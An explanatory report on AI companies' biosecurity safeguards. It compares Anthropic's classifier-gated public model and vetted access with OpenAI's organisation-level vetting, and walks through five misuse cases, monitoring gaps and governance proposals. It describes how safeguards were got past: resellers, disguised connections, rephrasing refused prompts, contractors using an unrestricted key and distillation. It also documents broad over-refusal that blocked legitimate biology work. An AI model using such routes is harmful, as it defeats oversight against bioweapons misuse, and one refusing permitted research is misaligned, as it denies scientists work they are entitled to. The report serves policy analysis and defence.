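A DNA supplier first sees a project when a scientist places an order. AI companies may see the months of planning and analysis before the order, because many scientists now use a model for that work. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to use this earlier view to restrict experts as well as novices. Each gives the public a model that limits its help with advanced biology, and gives vetted users one with fewer limits.

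### The public model and the vetted one

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Mythos 5.2, which requires approval. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' questions and Fable's answers for advanced biology. When one detects it, the less capable Opus 5 usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff write rules about what to allow and block, then train the classifier on examples. They deliberately set the boundary to catch some questions that are very likely harmless. Fable will explain a blood test or help with biology homework, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus.

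According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Scientists who need more help can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as a partnership with the US government. Members get safeguards designed for professional research, while protections in other fields stay in place. In September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use the then-current Mythos model, though Anthropic planned to give access to others in the US and abroad.

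OpenAI relies more heavily on vetting. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated questions, though the model should still refuse requests that would help someone make a weapon. Applicants for access must show that they have a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, good oversight of their research and the ability to control who uses the model. OpenAI also verifies that companies and other non-government applicants are genuine and screens them for compliance problems. Selected government bodies can apply for work on public health and biodefence.

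The approved organisation then chooses its own users. It must give them no more access than they need, guard against misuse by insiders and remove people who no longer have a reason to use the model. OpenAI uses classifiers, account data, information from the organisation and sometimes a specialist's review to look for signs of misuse. It can ask for an explanation, or restrict or revoke the organisation's access. But no automated monitor blocks answers as the model writes them, so if the model failed to refuse a harmful request, the user would have the answer before anyone could intervene.

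### Five cases of scientists using Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, contains the company's most detailed evidence about expert users. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Anthropic's models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The scientists had got around the company's regional restrictions, often through resellers or disguised connections. Anthropic did not name their institutions or countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

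| Case | Affiliation | Why the purpose was unclear | What Anthropic's controls did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apparently civilian researchers, with work planned at a military institute | The work could lead to treatments or to a more harmful virus | Blocked the original requests; the company later banned the accounts |
| 2 | A researcher at a credible institution | The work could help identify dangerous natural strains or create them | Confined the work to older, weaker models until the ban |
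| 3 | A state-associated disease laboratory | The same knowledge could help weaken a virus or strengthen it | Let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | A state-supported research programme | The stated aim was new medicines, but the methods could also yield incapacitating agents | Let most of the work proceed until the ban |
| 5 | A national research programme | The stated aims were mostly medical, but the researcher wanted the agents' identities kept vague in reports | Let most of the work proceed until the ban |

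The classifiers let most of the toxin work in the last two cases through because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and these scientists were designing new compounds. The classifiers worked as intended but did little to restrain experts. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they don't show how well the broader classifiers on those models would have performed.

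Anthropic says it banned the accounts in cases 4 and 5 for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to decide what the scientists intended. Prosecutors similarly used a wire fraud charge to convict Larry Wayne Harris over the plague bacteria he bought in 1995. The weakness of relying on regional rules is that a scientist who did the same work in a country where Anthropic sells its models would not have broken them.

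Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, drew a stronger conclusion than Anthropic did. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes him as seeing "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for weapons. Weber may be right about some of the institutions, but the published details don't establish it. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

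The cases are better evidence that experts want these models than that the models have made them more dangerous. In the second case, Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given mainly clerical help. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but a specialist could presumably have written it without the model. The five cases are also a selected sample, because disguised connections and reseller accounts give investigators something to look for. An expert with an ordinary account at a well-known university would be harder to notice.

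### How reliable the filters have been

SecureBio tested OpenAI's safeguards after the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. SecureBio reports that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, and that the best models it has tested refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

Wrongly refusing even 1% of safe questions can affect many people. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, 100 of them high-risk. At SecureBio's rates, the model would refuse 66 of the high-risk questions and answer the other 34. It would also refuse about 10,000 safe questions, so only about one refusal in 150 would involve a high-risk question. A person who rephrased a refused request twice would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent. Repeated attempts also leave a record, which is a reason to combine filters with monitoring.

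Controls on AI models can also fail because a company accidentally switches them off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and assess the answers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by its novice threshold.

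Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

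That sample is small for the group in which misuse would have been easiest to hide. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with a vendor. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, and five of the 378 were genuine attempts at misuse, staff would have had about a two in three chance of missing all five. The company still considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere in its controls.

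A second failure on the same platforms involved a much more capable model. A few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Its own monitoring did not flag either incident in time.

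### AI controls and research oversight compared

Verifying users resembles the background checks on people who handle select agents. However, the Justice Department checks each person, while OpenAI mainly checks organisations and lets them choose their users. OpenAI can consider whether the planned work makes sense, which a criminal record can't show, but it is no better able than the Justice Department to recognise a trusted insider with bad intentions. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have looked like an ideal applicant for biodefence access.

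Classifiers play a role similar to the lists of worrying experiments in research policy, but they don't depend on scientists to recognise and declare that their work is on a list. A classifier checks each request, whether a government or a company is paying for the research, and can refuse it at once. No American policy required a review of the privately funded horsepox project, but if its scientists had planned it with today's Fable, the classifier would probably have passed their virology questions to Opus.

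Companies can also revise a classifier quickly. Anthropic substantially rewrote Fable's biology rules within about two months of the model's launch, while the US government published its latest research policy almost eleven months after its deadline. But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly, without consulting the public.

A classifier can use only the text of a conversation. In the first of Anthropic's five cases, later documents described the changes to the virus as removing functions rather than adding them. A university committee can ask the scientist what that description means, visit the laboratory and talk to colleagues. Duke's committee discussed one investigator's whole experiment and, as a result, persuaded the investigator to replace a toxin component with a harmless substitute.

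Monitoring works better than institutional review once work has begun. A committee usually reads a plan at the start and depends on what the investigator tells it, while a record of conversations can show how a project changes. In the fifth case, Anthropic could see that the researcher wanted progress reports to be vague about which agents the project involved, so it knew more than someone who read only the reports.

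However, Anthropic keeps such records for only 30 days by default, while the 2014 policy requires institutions to keep records of their reviews for at least eight years. A research programme can run for years, so the company may be unable to reconstruct how the programme developed unless something looked suspicious early on.

Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets large customers keep the monitoring data on their own infrastructure. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review. This protects trade secrets and patients' data, but the reviewers will work for an organisation with an interest in the research, which is already a weakness of university committees. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without the 30-day retention.

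The largest difference is that a company can close an account but has no legal power to inspect a laboratory, seize a pathogen or stop an experiment. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them, but the platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic had shared its findings with government authorities, who may have no power over a laboratory in another country.

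### Models outside the companies' control

These controls also depend on the model running on the company's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer then has no record of what people ask and no way to revoke a copy. Developers can remove dangerous data before release, but further training may undo that protection, as the AI Security Institute found with protein models.

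Some of the most useful tools for experts are already openly available. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3, a protein design system, as open-source software in December 2025. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that it is about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that used to require several specialised models. Experts described the advances of that period as refinements rather than a fundamental change, and the tool has obvious medical uses. But when a company vets people before letting them design proteins with its own model, that vetting doesn't cover people who download RFdiffusion3.

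Users can also switch to a competitor. The platform in Anthropic's first case began using models with looser safeguards for requests that Claude would refuse. Unless the alternatives are much less capable, a company with stricter safeguards mainly loses a customer.

Dangerous biological abilities may also spread when one model is trained on another's answers. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's safeguards don't carry over to models trained this way. In Anthropic's own research, such a model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contained little biology, because it had learned to reason better in general. If that is right, blocking biology questions won't by itself keep these abilities from spreading. Anthropic competes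 with these laboratories, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Controls on the leading models can still delay misuse. If an unrestricted model took nine months to match a restricted one, the restriction would delay a determined user by up to nine months. The delay would probably be shorter for experts than for novices, because experts can use a weaker model and correct more of its mistakes.

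### Complaints about blocked research

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery when it launched the model in June 2026. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that an older model would answer some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, had said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covered all users, so it did not show how often the safeguards affected biologists. Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

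Anthropic replied that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. In August it introduced a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Patients, students and doctors got most of the benefit. Anthropic said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models.

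OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. This does little to help scientists whose employers have no service agreement with the company. People interviewed for NTI also reported that safeguards often hindered beneficial work with coding agents.

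The restricted abilities are valuable to medicine. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, a common early step in developing drugs, nearly half of its designs worked in tests by outside laboratories. The usual rate is 10% to 15%, so a team getting typical results would need to test roughly three to five times as many designs for each success. A biologist who has to use Opus would probably need fewer extra tests than that, because Opus may also do better than the usual rate.

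The number of blocked questions isn't enough to judge whether the safeguards are too strict, because it doesn't measure how much research the safeguards delayed or how much misuse they prevented. The five cases give some support to the companies' caution, since the scientists' requests looked like ordinary research. But the cases support verifying users more than broad blocking, because verification at least adds information about who is asking.

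### Who should do the vetting

Private companies now decide which scientists can use some of the most capable research tools. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objects that these companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Weber wants to limit access to trusted researchers and deny it to scientists working for Russia, China and North Korea. This would still require someone to decide which researchers are trusted.

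The US government already has a part in Anthropic's verification programme. It could go further and check individual applicants, as it does for people who seek access to select agents. Officials can consult intelligence that companies can't see, and a common system could stop someone rejected by one company from applying to another. However, American officials would then decide which foreign scientists could use the models, and a delay during an outbreak abroad could lead to deaths.

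Other proposals apply to the models rather than their users. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, instead of relying on voluntary consultations between companies and officials. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do this. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks.

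*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for independent assessments of that model and all other major releases, and proposes that the assessors publish their own conclusions. Anthropic could start without new legislation, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. As of August it had not done so, according to The Next Web. An auditor who tested only the public model would have missed the contractor gap, so an audit would also have to check whether the filters were running everywhere people could access the models.
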